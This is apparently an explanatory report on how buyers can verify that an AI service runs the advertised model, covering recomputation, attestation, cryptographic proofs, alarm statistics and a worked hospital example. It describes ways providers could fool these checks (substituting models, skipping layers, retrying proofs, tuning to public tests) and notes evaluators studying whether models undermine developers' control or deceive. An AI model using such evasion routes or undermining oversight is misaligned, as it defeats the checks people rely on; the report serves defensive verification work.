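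The result depends on which machines count as honest. With the 30-billion-weight model, one widely used software package running at full precision differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of the honest group in their main results. That is reasonable if the customer wants the reference behaviour, but a provider honestly running the model at full precision with that package could fail the test.

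The checker could avoid setting a threshold by reproducing the provider's conditions exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports results identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format and division of the model among chips were all the same. The text of other requests in the same batch made no difference. A single differing bit would then show that something had changed. However, the provider would have to record all these conditions, and the checker would need the same type of chip. Some software also produces different output from run to run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the first run token for token.

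#### Sending the model's internal numbers

A provider can make the check much more sensitive by sending some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. Each token has thousands of them, so Karvonen and colleagues compress the list by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides can generate from a shared seed. Lists that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression. With these compressed activations, the checker could detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999.

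An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues compared how much data each method needed to detect the 8-bit working memory with an AUC of at least 0.999.

| Model and hardware | DiFR activations | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of chip on both sides | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
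| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip on both sides | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of chip | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

DiFR needs less data in every row, but even 32 bytes per token is only 32 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The saving would matter more to a provider that had to store this data for every customer.

Activations show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the answer through the advertised model to get the right activations. Speed figures from Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this would cost less than honest service, although they argue that it would cost as much. If processing a finished text costs between a fifth and a third as much as writing it, and the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one,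 cheating costs between 30% and 43% as much as honest service. Comparing tokens with a shared seed closes this gap, because the small model would often choose different tokens.

#### Who can recompute an answer

Anybody can recompute an answer from an open model. At temperature 0 there is no random noise, so the customer doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the real model only for those requests. If the provider accepts a seed with every request, the customer can choose which answers to check after receiving them, so the provider can't run the real model only for tests. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking a 300-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent.

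For a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights to an auditor or let the auditor work on the developer's premises. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, but they wouldn't need the developer's word that the auditor has the right copy, because a copy that predicts the tokens customers receive is almost certainly the model that generated them. If whoever tested the model earlier kept a hash of its weights, comparing it with a hash of the auditor's copy would show whether they are the same model.

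Recomputation checks the system prompt as well as the weights, because an undisclosed prompt would change the model's scores and make them disagree with the recomputed ones. The provider therefore has to disclose the prompt to the checker. A filter that replaces finished answers needs a separate check.

### Attestation

A provider that won't share its weights can use a chip to provide evidence about them. The provider's own logs are poor evidence because the software under suspicion writes them, a problem that Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes as "the witness is also the suspect". Attestation moves part of the reporting to hardware that the provider's software can't rewrite.

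#### From start-up to answer

A hospital might want to ask a model about a drug dose, and the provider might run that model in a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor encrypts this machine's memory and blocks other software on the same computer from accessing it.

When the machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a register in the hardware:

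new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which the machine loaded them. The serving software then loads the weights and hashes them too. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this can work when the weights are secret. The serving software is open source, so the hospital can confirm that it hashes whatever weights it loads. The hospital can then compare hashes without seeing the weights.

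Before asking its question, the hospital sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware puts the nonce, the recorded hashes and the public key of the machine's encrypted connection into a report, and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. A GPU has to produce a report too, so on the system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a customer checks both that report and one from the main processor.

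The hospital verifies the signatures, checks that the report contains its nonce, and compares the hashes with the values it expects. If everything matches, it sends the question over the connection whose key was in the report. The nonce prevents the provider from reusing a report it saved before changing the software, and the connection key prevents it from showing a report from one machine and sending the question to another.

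Sokolov tested the main steps with a software imitation of a security chip and a stand-in value in place of an actual model's hash. An unchanged system passed. When Sokolov changed the recorded hash for the model, the signature was still valid but the hash no longer matched. An old report failed against a new nonce, and a false record of the model's output failed when paired with a genuine report. The experiment shows that the procedure works as designed, but not how well any real chip resists attack.

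#### What the hashes leave out

An attestation covers only what goes into the hashes. A provider could attest the same software and weights on Monday and Tuesday but add a system prompt on the second day telling the model to refer every question about medicines to a pharmacist. If the software treats the prompt as ordinary input, the two days' attestation reports will match. A filter on a second machine could also replace the answer after it leaves the attested machine.

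The provider can extend the attestation, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), where the hardware key signs a statement linking a hash of the weights to the inputs, the system prompt and the output. This identifies the prompt behind a particular answer, but the hospital would still need the prompt, or a trusted hash of it, to know whether it was the right one.

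Attesting one part of the route can also give a false impression of the whole. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attested router built to stop a dishonest operator from reading or changing messages between customers and AI providers. The protected part has only 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds per request. A customer can verify that it passes messages on unchanged. But the design assumes that the provider is honest, so the router would still pass attestation if the provider substituted a different model.

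Xie and colleagues also point out that a hash identifies code without showing that the code is safe. Somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the attested hash. They kept the protected part small to make this practical. In a trial, they planted ten violations of its security rules. One AI coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten.

*Attestable Audit* shows how to connect an old safety test to a running service. An auditor's program tests the secret weights inside a confidential machine and signs the score together with a hash of the weights. If a customer later sees the same hash in the service's attestation, the score applies to the weights now running. This answers much of the hospital's question about last month's test, but the provider may have changed the prompt, filters or settings since then.

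#### A sealed transponder

Attestation requires the provider's machine to send a report, so unlike a radar echo, it is not an independent measurement. A provider that doesn't want to be checked can leave the feature off. Whether the provider can change what the report contains is a harder question.

Sokolov compares attestation to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and investigators open, and the provider's own records to a logbook that the crew writes. The comparison works well for software attacks but is weaker for physical ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that chip makers design attestation hardware to resist software attackers, including someone who controls the operating system, but not someone with physical access. A provider that owns its data centre has that access for years.

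Attestation is most like a transponder that the manufacturer has sealed. Its reply is much harder to forge than an ordinary transponder's, but it still comes from the aircraft being checked. A provider that rents machines from a cloud company would find it harder to cheat, because it would need the cloud company's help to tamper with the chips. Customers might reasonably accept attestation in that case but want site inspections where the provider owns the hardware.

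Attestation also has the opposite strengths to primary radar. It can identify a system exactly, down to a single changed weight, but it provides no information about machines that don't take part.

#### Deployment in late 2026

The hardware is already on sale and doesn't slow large models much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and has almost no effect on the speed of one with 70 billion.

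Companies have mostly adopted attestation to keep customers' data private. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere introduced it in September so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company could read what customers send. Cohere also planned to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Publishing the software would also help outsiders check the model, since a hash is of little use to them if they can't see the code behind it.

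Common formats are at an earlier stage. In August, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced TRACE, an open standard for evidence about running AI systems, with AMD and Intel among its partners. The company also has a standard for restricting a model's weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. Ansari rates a method as deployable when a major provider uses the underlying technology, even if nobody has shown that it is reliable enough for regulation.

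### Cryptographic proof

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip maker. Attestation also ties the check to particular GPUs and, according to Song, doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a practical problem for a service like Claude, which runs on three types of chip.

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider computes a file to go with the answer, and anyone can check the file without having the weights or trusting the hardware. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the weights or the hidden prompt.

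#### The cost of a full proof

The drawback of cryptographic proof is the amount of computing the provider has to do. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For the 13-billion-weight version, proving took 803 seconds.

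Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days, calculated by multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000. That is probably far too high. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token. At that rate, 803 seconds is enough to prove about 2,000 tokens in a single pass, so the provider could prove a finished answer of that length in minutes.

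Newer systems are faster. *Sable* was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it ran on a better GPU, but Sable doesn't hide the weights. Song reports that another system, FlashProve, has proved answers from a 400-billion-weight model in about 72 times the computing time needed to process the prompt.

Most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas the service uses rounded decimals. Whole numbers are easier to handle in a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that one proof for Llama 2 70B took 13.9 hours, including 13.5 hours to run the whole-number version. According to Song, that method's whole-number model picks the same token as a full-precision one only about 85% of the time. A valid proof could therefore describe a calculation that would have given the customer a different answer.

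#### How FlashProve-Next works

Song's system proves statements about the calculation the service actually ran. The provider first publishes a short code, model_id, computed from the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. The code reveals none of these, but the provider can't later claim that it stood for something else. Changing the committed system changes its identifier, a property that Ristea and Mavroudis found missing from version strings.

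The service then answers requests as usual while recording the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. After answering, the provider commits to this record together with the request, the answer and a random number from the customer. A hash of the commitment determines which blocks the proof must cover, so the provider can't choose only blocks it calculated correctly. For each selected block, the proof shows that the output follows from the input and the committed weights, within the rounding error that the hardware could produce in a correct calculation.

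Checking a sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If half the computation is wrong, one random sample misses the problem with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability

(1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

The provider could change some random data in its commitment, get a different selection of blocks and try again in private until it gets a lucky one. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is at most about

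2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or one in 2.2 trillion.

FlashProve-Next takes 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools, which cover processing the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. With a single pool, a provider could hide cheating in a small part of the work. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generating the answer takes only about 5% of the computation, so a model that is cheaper to run could write the whole answer while about 95% of the computation remained correct.

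#### What the tolerance permits

Because the default threshold is one half, the provider can get just under half of the computation in a pool wrong, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time.

Song chose this threshold to catch providers trying to save money, whose shortcuts usually affect nearly all of the computation. In tests on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit quantization put blocks representing 68% of the computation outside the permitted error. Song also counts a block as wrong if the blocks feeding it are wrong, which raised the figure to 100%. Substituting a different model also gave 100%.

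That extra rule addresses a loophole. A provider could skip every second layer of the model and record zeros as the inputs to the missing calculations. Zero times any weight is zero, so almost every recorded calculation would be correct. In Song's test, this saved 38% of the computation, yet blocks accounting for only about 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. The paper gives two figures for that share under the new rule, 99% and 38%. If the lower one is right, the cheat would still pass at the default threshold, although skipping so many layers ruins the answers. Song's guarantee doesn't cover some more elaborate cheats.

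For a hospital, the tolerance for replaced tokens matters more. In a 200-token answer about a medicine, the provider could replace 99 tokens, and changing one or two might alter the dose. Song explicitly excludes such small changes. A passing proof is therefore good evidence that the provider didn't replace the whole model to save money, but it doesn't show that every word came from the model.

A stricter threshold is possible but makes the proof much more work. If only 10% of the computation is wrong, 105 samples all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about 1 in 64,000, so a provider with a fast computer could retry until it passed. Song calculates that a 10% threshold needs 691 samples per pool, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a provider could replace 19 of the 200 tokens.

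Version 1 also doesn't cover text from other models in the served system, such as separate filters or models that summarize the main model's reasoning. The proof links an answer to a model_id, but somebody still has to establish what that code stands for. The hospital could do so by collecting proofs during its safety test and checking that later answers carry the same code.

#### How long it takes

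Song's fastest full proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, took 450 seconds on one GPU, or 570 seconds with preparation. The proof file was 8 mebibytes, and checking it took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. The 10.1-millisecond checking time also given in the paper is for a tiny test calculation with 64 rows.

This faster version takes 51 samples per pool instead of 105. To limit retries, an outside party has to supply the random seed after the provider has committed to its record. With 2³⁰ attempts, the chance of passing with half the computation wrong is at most about 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁵¹ = 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. The version with 105 samples took 3,878 seconds on a less powerful GPU, about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer, which had 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and 10 visible tokens.

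Even the faster version takes about 100 times as long as answering. Song suggests proving only about 1% of answers, which would roughly double a provider's computing. The estimate comes from a very small model, and a full proof for a leading commercial model would take much more computing.

Proofs take almost no computing time if they establish much less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals only those along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds. But the customer sees only a very small part of the calculation, and the provider has to reveal the weights along the path.

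### Comparing the methods

| Check | What the customer must trust | Extra cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Whoever signs it | Very low | That this answer belongs to this request; not the weights or hidden prompts |
| Recomputation | The checker and its copy of the weights | About a tenth of a cent for 300 tokens | Weights, number format, sampling and any disclosed prompt; filters only if the checker has them |
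| Attestation | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machines | Usually a few per cent of speed, plus suitable hardware | Exactly the software and data in the hashes |
| Proof (FlashProve-Next) | The cryptography, and the link between model_id and the advertised model | About 100 times the computing for each answer proved, on a very small model | Weights, number format, hidden prompt and sampling, up to the tolerance; not separate filters |

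Recomputation is the best choice for open models because it takes little compute and can detect quantization from a single answer. For closed models, attestation is the only one of the stronger checks that a large service could run on every request today. A developer could also combine the two by letting an auditor recompute answers inside an attested machine, which would keep the weights secret from the auditor.

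Customers can recompute an open model's answers at temperature 0 without asking anyone. The other checks need the provider's consent, and a reseller that swaps models has no reason to give it. Customers can make a check a condition of buying, as Xie and colleagues suggest organisations do with attested routers. A refusal would still be weak evidence of cheating, because an honest provider may have unsuitable chips or want to keep its prompts secret.

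## What to do when the report and the measurement disagree

Checking an AI service is only useful if the buyer has decided beforehand what to do about each result. Air traffic controllers, for example, aren't allowed to use a transponder's altitude readout to keep aircraft apart if they can't validate it. They can still handle the flight in other ways, such as asking the pilot for altitudes over the radio.

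Similarly, the buyer of an AI service should not apply a safety result to a system whose identity it can't confirm. A hospital in that position could keep using the service to draft appointment letters, but should treat its answers about medicines as untested.

### The possible states

In the table, the report is whatever the provider says about the system, such as its version string, and the measurement is the buyer's own check.

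| State | Likely innocent causes | Likely culpable causes | Next test | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | The report is true | The provider recognises the test questions and treats them specially | New questions from another account, on a schedule | Apply the safety result until the next check is due |
| They disagree | An unannounced update, a routing fault, a hidden prompt or an outdated reference | A cheaper model or a quantized copy under the old label | The same test on the reference model, then a different kind of test on the service | Stop applying the safety result; use staff or another service that has passed |
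| The report is missing | The provider retired the field, or a router removed it | The provider is hiding a change | Compare the answers with the last confirmed reference, and ask for the label | Don't apply the safety result until the answers match |
| The measurement is missing | Nobody ran the test, or no trusted copy exists | The provider blocks accounts that send tests | Test from another account, or ask for attestation | Rely on the last pass only until a date fixed in advance |

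For most buyers the measurement is missing, because they have never checked at all.

The interim action is the same whether the cause is innocent or culpable.

When the report and the measurement disagree, the buyer should first suspect the test. The FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems* tells controllers to switch off altitude readouts on all their screens, where possible, if faulty ground equipment keeps producing invalid ones. Similarly, the buyer's test may be faulty if several unrelated services fail on the same morning, or if the reference model fails when tested against itself.

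Agreement can also be misleading, because a provider may have prepared for the test. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the questions into a public set, so that anyone can repeat the check, and a private set that the tester changes over time. If a service still passes the public questions but starts failing the private ones, the provider may have tuned it to the public set.

### How much one alarm proves

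Suppose that 2% of services have swapped the advertised model for another, and that a test catches 90% of swaps and wrongly flags 1% of honest services. Of 10,000 services, 200 have swapped and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 honest ones. The chance that a flagged service has swapped is therefore

180 / (180 + 98) ≈ 65%

A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 162 of the 180 swapped services but only about one of the 98 honest ones, so two alarms raise the chance of a swap to 99.4%. The first test passes 20 swapped services and 9,702 honest ones, so a pass on that test lowers the chance of a swap from 2% to 0.2%.

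After an alarm and then a pass, the chance is still about 16%, which is higher than where the buyer started. A second pass lowers it to 1.8% and a third to 0.2%.

A second alarm raises the chance of a swap this much only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. Suppose both use reference answers that the buyer recorded before the developer openly updated the model. If that is why all 98 honest services failed the first test, they will fail the second too. If the swapped services also fail again, the chance stays at 65%. If the outdated reference caused half of the false alarms, a second alarm would still raise the chance only to 77%. Rerunning a test with fresh questions reduces errors due to chance but doesn't correct outdated reference answers, so the second test should use newly collected ones and, if possible, a different kind of evidence.

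The starting figure also matters. Nearly half of the reseller endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested failed to match the advertised model. If a buyer assumes a 40% chance of a mismatch for such a reseller, one alarm raises it to 98%, but one pass lowers it only to 6%. A reseller that has passed would still be riskier than an unchecked ordinary host.

Before running any test, buyers can estimate this starting chance by finding out who sells the service. Zhang and colleagues distinguish documented sales channels, which name their legal entity and the route a request takes, from "shadow" channels, which usually don't. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow services the team found, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote the paper.

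The calculation so far omits honest changes. Suppose 2% of services have swapped models, another 5% have changed legitimately but without an announcement, and the test flags 60% of these legitimate changes. After one alarm, the chance of a swap is only 31%, while the chance of a legitimate change is 52%. A second test may not distinguish them, because both are real changes. The buyer would therefore have weak grounds for accusing anyone of fraud. But there is an 84% chance that the system has changed, which is ample reason to stop relying on an old safety test.

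### How often to repeat the check

A long-range radar scans each aircraft about every ten seconds, so the positions a controller sees are rarely more than seconds old. An audit of an AI system may be weeks old when somebody relies on it, and the provider can change the system in a minute.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe two unattractive options for a regulator that has certified a model. The regulator can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every later answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. They recommend running a cheap behavioural test continuously between formal audits. This makes sense because a full safety audit can take weeks, while an identity test can cost less than a dollar. The buyer can run the identity test daily and repeat the safety audit when the model fails it.

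Suppose the buyer tests every T days, and each test has a chance s of catching a change. A change happens, on average, halfway between two tests, and every miss adds another interval. The average delay before an alarm is

T × (1/s − 1/2)

With s at 0.9, a daily test takes about 0.6 days to raise an alarm and a monthly one about 18 days. If a hospital's staff act on 400 answers about medicines a day, they would use roughly 240 answers from the changed system before the alarm under daily testing and 7,300 under monthly testing. The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the change, so testing every hour won't help if the test can't tell an 8-bit copy from the original.

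An alarm is less likely to indicate a real change if the service passed a test recently. The 2% in the earlier example applied to a service nobody had checked. If a service passed yesterday, the chance that it has changed since then might be 0.1%. One alarm raises that chance to only 8%, a second independent alarm raises it to 89%, and a third to 99.9%. The software should therefore run the second test automatically within minutes, hold back high-risk answers until it finishes, and call a person only if that test fails too.

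Controllers must validate an altitude again after losing and regaining a track. Similarly, a buyer could run an extra check when a service returns from an outage, loses or changes its label, or suddenly becomes faster, and when the buyer moves to a new host.

### Getting the alert to someone who can act

An engineering team that receives dozens of automatic emails a day could easily delete one reporting a failed identity test, as controllers deleted the alerts for flight LAV4651.

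The FAA rules specify who must be told about a problem. If an aircraft's altitude stays invalid, the controller gives its callsign to the supervisor. If a transponder fails, the next controller to handle the flight must also be told. In a hospital, the alert should go to a named person with the authority to take the service out of use, and then to every department that uses it.

The alert should look different from routine notices, and nobody should be able to close it without entering a reason. It also needs a default action in case nobody responds. After 15 minutes, for example, the software could start sending questions about medicines to the pharmacists. A missed alert would then take up some of the pharmacists' time, but patients would not receive unchecked answers.

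Deciding when to tell the provider is harder. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers they were auditing, because that could have changed how the services behaved. But an honest provider can fix a fault sooner if someone reports it, and detailed reports from users helped Anthropic find its routing errors in 2025. It is a reasonable compromise to wait a few hours to finish the second test and save the evidence, but a delay of several weeks would be hard to defend if other customers were getting bad answers.

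### What to record

Poor records can make a dispute impossible to settle. In late December 2025, there were reports that xAI's model Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded changes. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

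For each test, passes included, a buyer should keep:

- the time in UTC, the account used and the region
- the complete request, with its settings and any seed
- the complete response, with the version string, the provider's request number and the number of tokens billed
- the reference answers, and how and when the buyer obtained them
- the test's code and the threshold, which the buyer must fix before seeing the result

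The passed checks show when the system's report last matched the measurement, and therefore which answers someone needs to review. The provider can use its request number to find the same request in its own logs.

A provider could object that the buyer edited the log afterwards. To counter this, the buyer can compute a hash of each day's log and send it to an outside party, such as a lawyer or a timestamping service. This proves that the log hasn't changed since that day, but not that the provider sent the answers in it. Only a signed receipt from the provider would prove that. If the dispute reaches an arbitrator, the buyer can show the private questions only to the arbitrator and keep using them.

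A complaint should claim no more than the evidence supports. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say there is evidence of a substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model.

### Who should run the check

The buyer has the strongest motive to test and can use the same account, region and settings as in the real work, so the test shows the answers that matter. But each buyer sees only a small part of the service. If a fault affects 1% of accounts, and always the same ones, a single buyer has a 99% chance of never seeing it, however many tests they run. If 300 buyers with separate accounts pooled their results, there would be a 95% chance that the fault affected at least one of them.

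A reseller or router could do this pooling, because it already handles many customers' requests and can compare hosts that offer the same model. That makes it a good place for the check if it is honest, but a dishonest reseller would be checking itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of the 17 shadow services ran on open-source software that can route and retry requests automatically, so even a reseller's staff may not know which supplier produced a given answer.

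A regulator can demand access that no customer could get. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's law on frontier AI requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" of their systems. The law still relies on the developer to report the change. They recommend attestation for regulators, because a provider facing penalties may have a reason to hide a change. They recommend behavioural tests for researchers who want to know whether they are repeating an experiment on the same system.

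An independent evaluator can use the service as a customer would and also examine the developer's records. Two leading developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies in autumn 2026, but neither has said that the job includes checking which system customers receive.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, and it decides what those categories cover.

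The stated purpose of the access is to assess risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The access could also support a check on deployment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can follow the company's deployment decisions and verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which would include a promise to keep customers on the tested configuration if Anthropic made one. The announcement also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

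OpenAI's programme is further from a deployment check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it is to examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
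| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This is a sensible rule for cooperative reports, and a check on a deployed system could use it too.

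Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not "employee-like". OpenAI decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

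These remits are reasonable, since a model that undermines its developers' control is more dangerous than a mislabelled one. But they leave a gap, because Transluce may publish results only about released models, and customers who read those results will want to know whether the model Transluce examined is the one behind the public API.

An embedded team could narrow that gap with little effort. While it has access to the model, it could record the model's answers to a few hundred questions, publish some of them and keep the rest private. Outsiders could then compare the public service's answers with a reference obtained outside that service. Customers who buy a closed model directly from its developer have no such reference today. The team would also have to record the system prompt and surrounding software, because testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software that turns it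 into an agent, as Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face points out in the EconoTimes article.

### A 30-day check

Suppose a hospital wants to use an open model with 70 billion weights. A hosting company offers the model at 16-bit precision without adding a system prompt. The hospital has two tests, each of which catches 90% of changes and wrongly flags 1% of unchanged services. The first compares the service's answers with stored reference answers. The second recomputes the service's answers at temperature 0 on a rented machine.

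Before it starts, the hospital writes down its thresholds and names the pharmacist who will receive alerts. It will use answers about medicines only while the chance of a change is below 1%. After one confirmed, unannounced change, it will keep the host only if the host explains the change and then passes a week of checks. After a second such change, it will stop using the host.

To set a baseline on day 1, a technician downloads the weights, compares their hash with the developer's and records reference answers. The technician runs both tests on the hospital's own copy and then on the service, and both systems pass. The same day, the hospital asks the service 400 questions about medicines and is satisfied with the answers. That safety result therefore applies to a system that matched the reference on a known date.

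From day 2 to day 16, the hospital runs the first test once a day at a random time, alternating between two accounts. On day 9 the test raises an alarm, but the second test, run ten minutes later, passes. Before the tests, the chance that the service had changed since the day before was 0.1%. The two results together raise it to 0.9%, just under the limit, so the hospital logs the event and carries on. An honest service has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 daily tests.

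On day 17, the first test fails at 09:40 and the second at 09:50. This puts the chance of a change at 89% and sets off the alarm, though the version string has not changed. The software sends all questions about medicines to the pharmacists, and the named pharmacist confirms the alert at 09:58. The service keeps drafting letters.

The technician now looks for a fault in the hospital's own equipment. The reference copy still passes both tests, and so does another company's service running the same model, so a broken test or an outdated reference is unlikely. The technician then makes a 4-bit copy of the weights, and its answers closely match the service's. That evening the hospital saves the logs and, without accusing the host of anything, writes to tell it that the service's answers no longer match the 16-bit model and do match a 4-bit copy.

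The last pass was at 14:10 on day 16. Pharmacists review all 310 answers about medicines logged between then and the alarm.

On day 19, the host replies that it had sent overflow traffic to 4-bit machines meant for a cheaper product, and that it has now stopped. The evidence fits this explanation, but it would also fit a deliberate attempt to save money, so the hospital can't tell whether this was an accident.

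From day 20 to day 26, the hospital checks the repair. If it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the host fixed the problem, two passed tests reduce the chance that the problem remains to 1%, and three reduce it to 0.1%. But overflow happens when the service is busy, so a pass at three in the morning is almost no evidence of a repair. The hospital moves its tests to weekday mornings and runs them from both accounts, and they pass all week.

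On day 27, the hospital repeats the safety test by asking the service the 400 questions again, because the identity tests might not detect a new filter that affects only questions about medicines. The results match those from day 1, so the pharmacists let the service resume answering questions about medicines.

On day 30, the hospital signs a one-year contract that requires notice before any change to the number format. The hospital can leave without penalty if the format changes again without notice. The daily tests continue, mostly at busy times.
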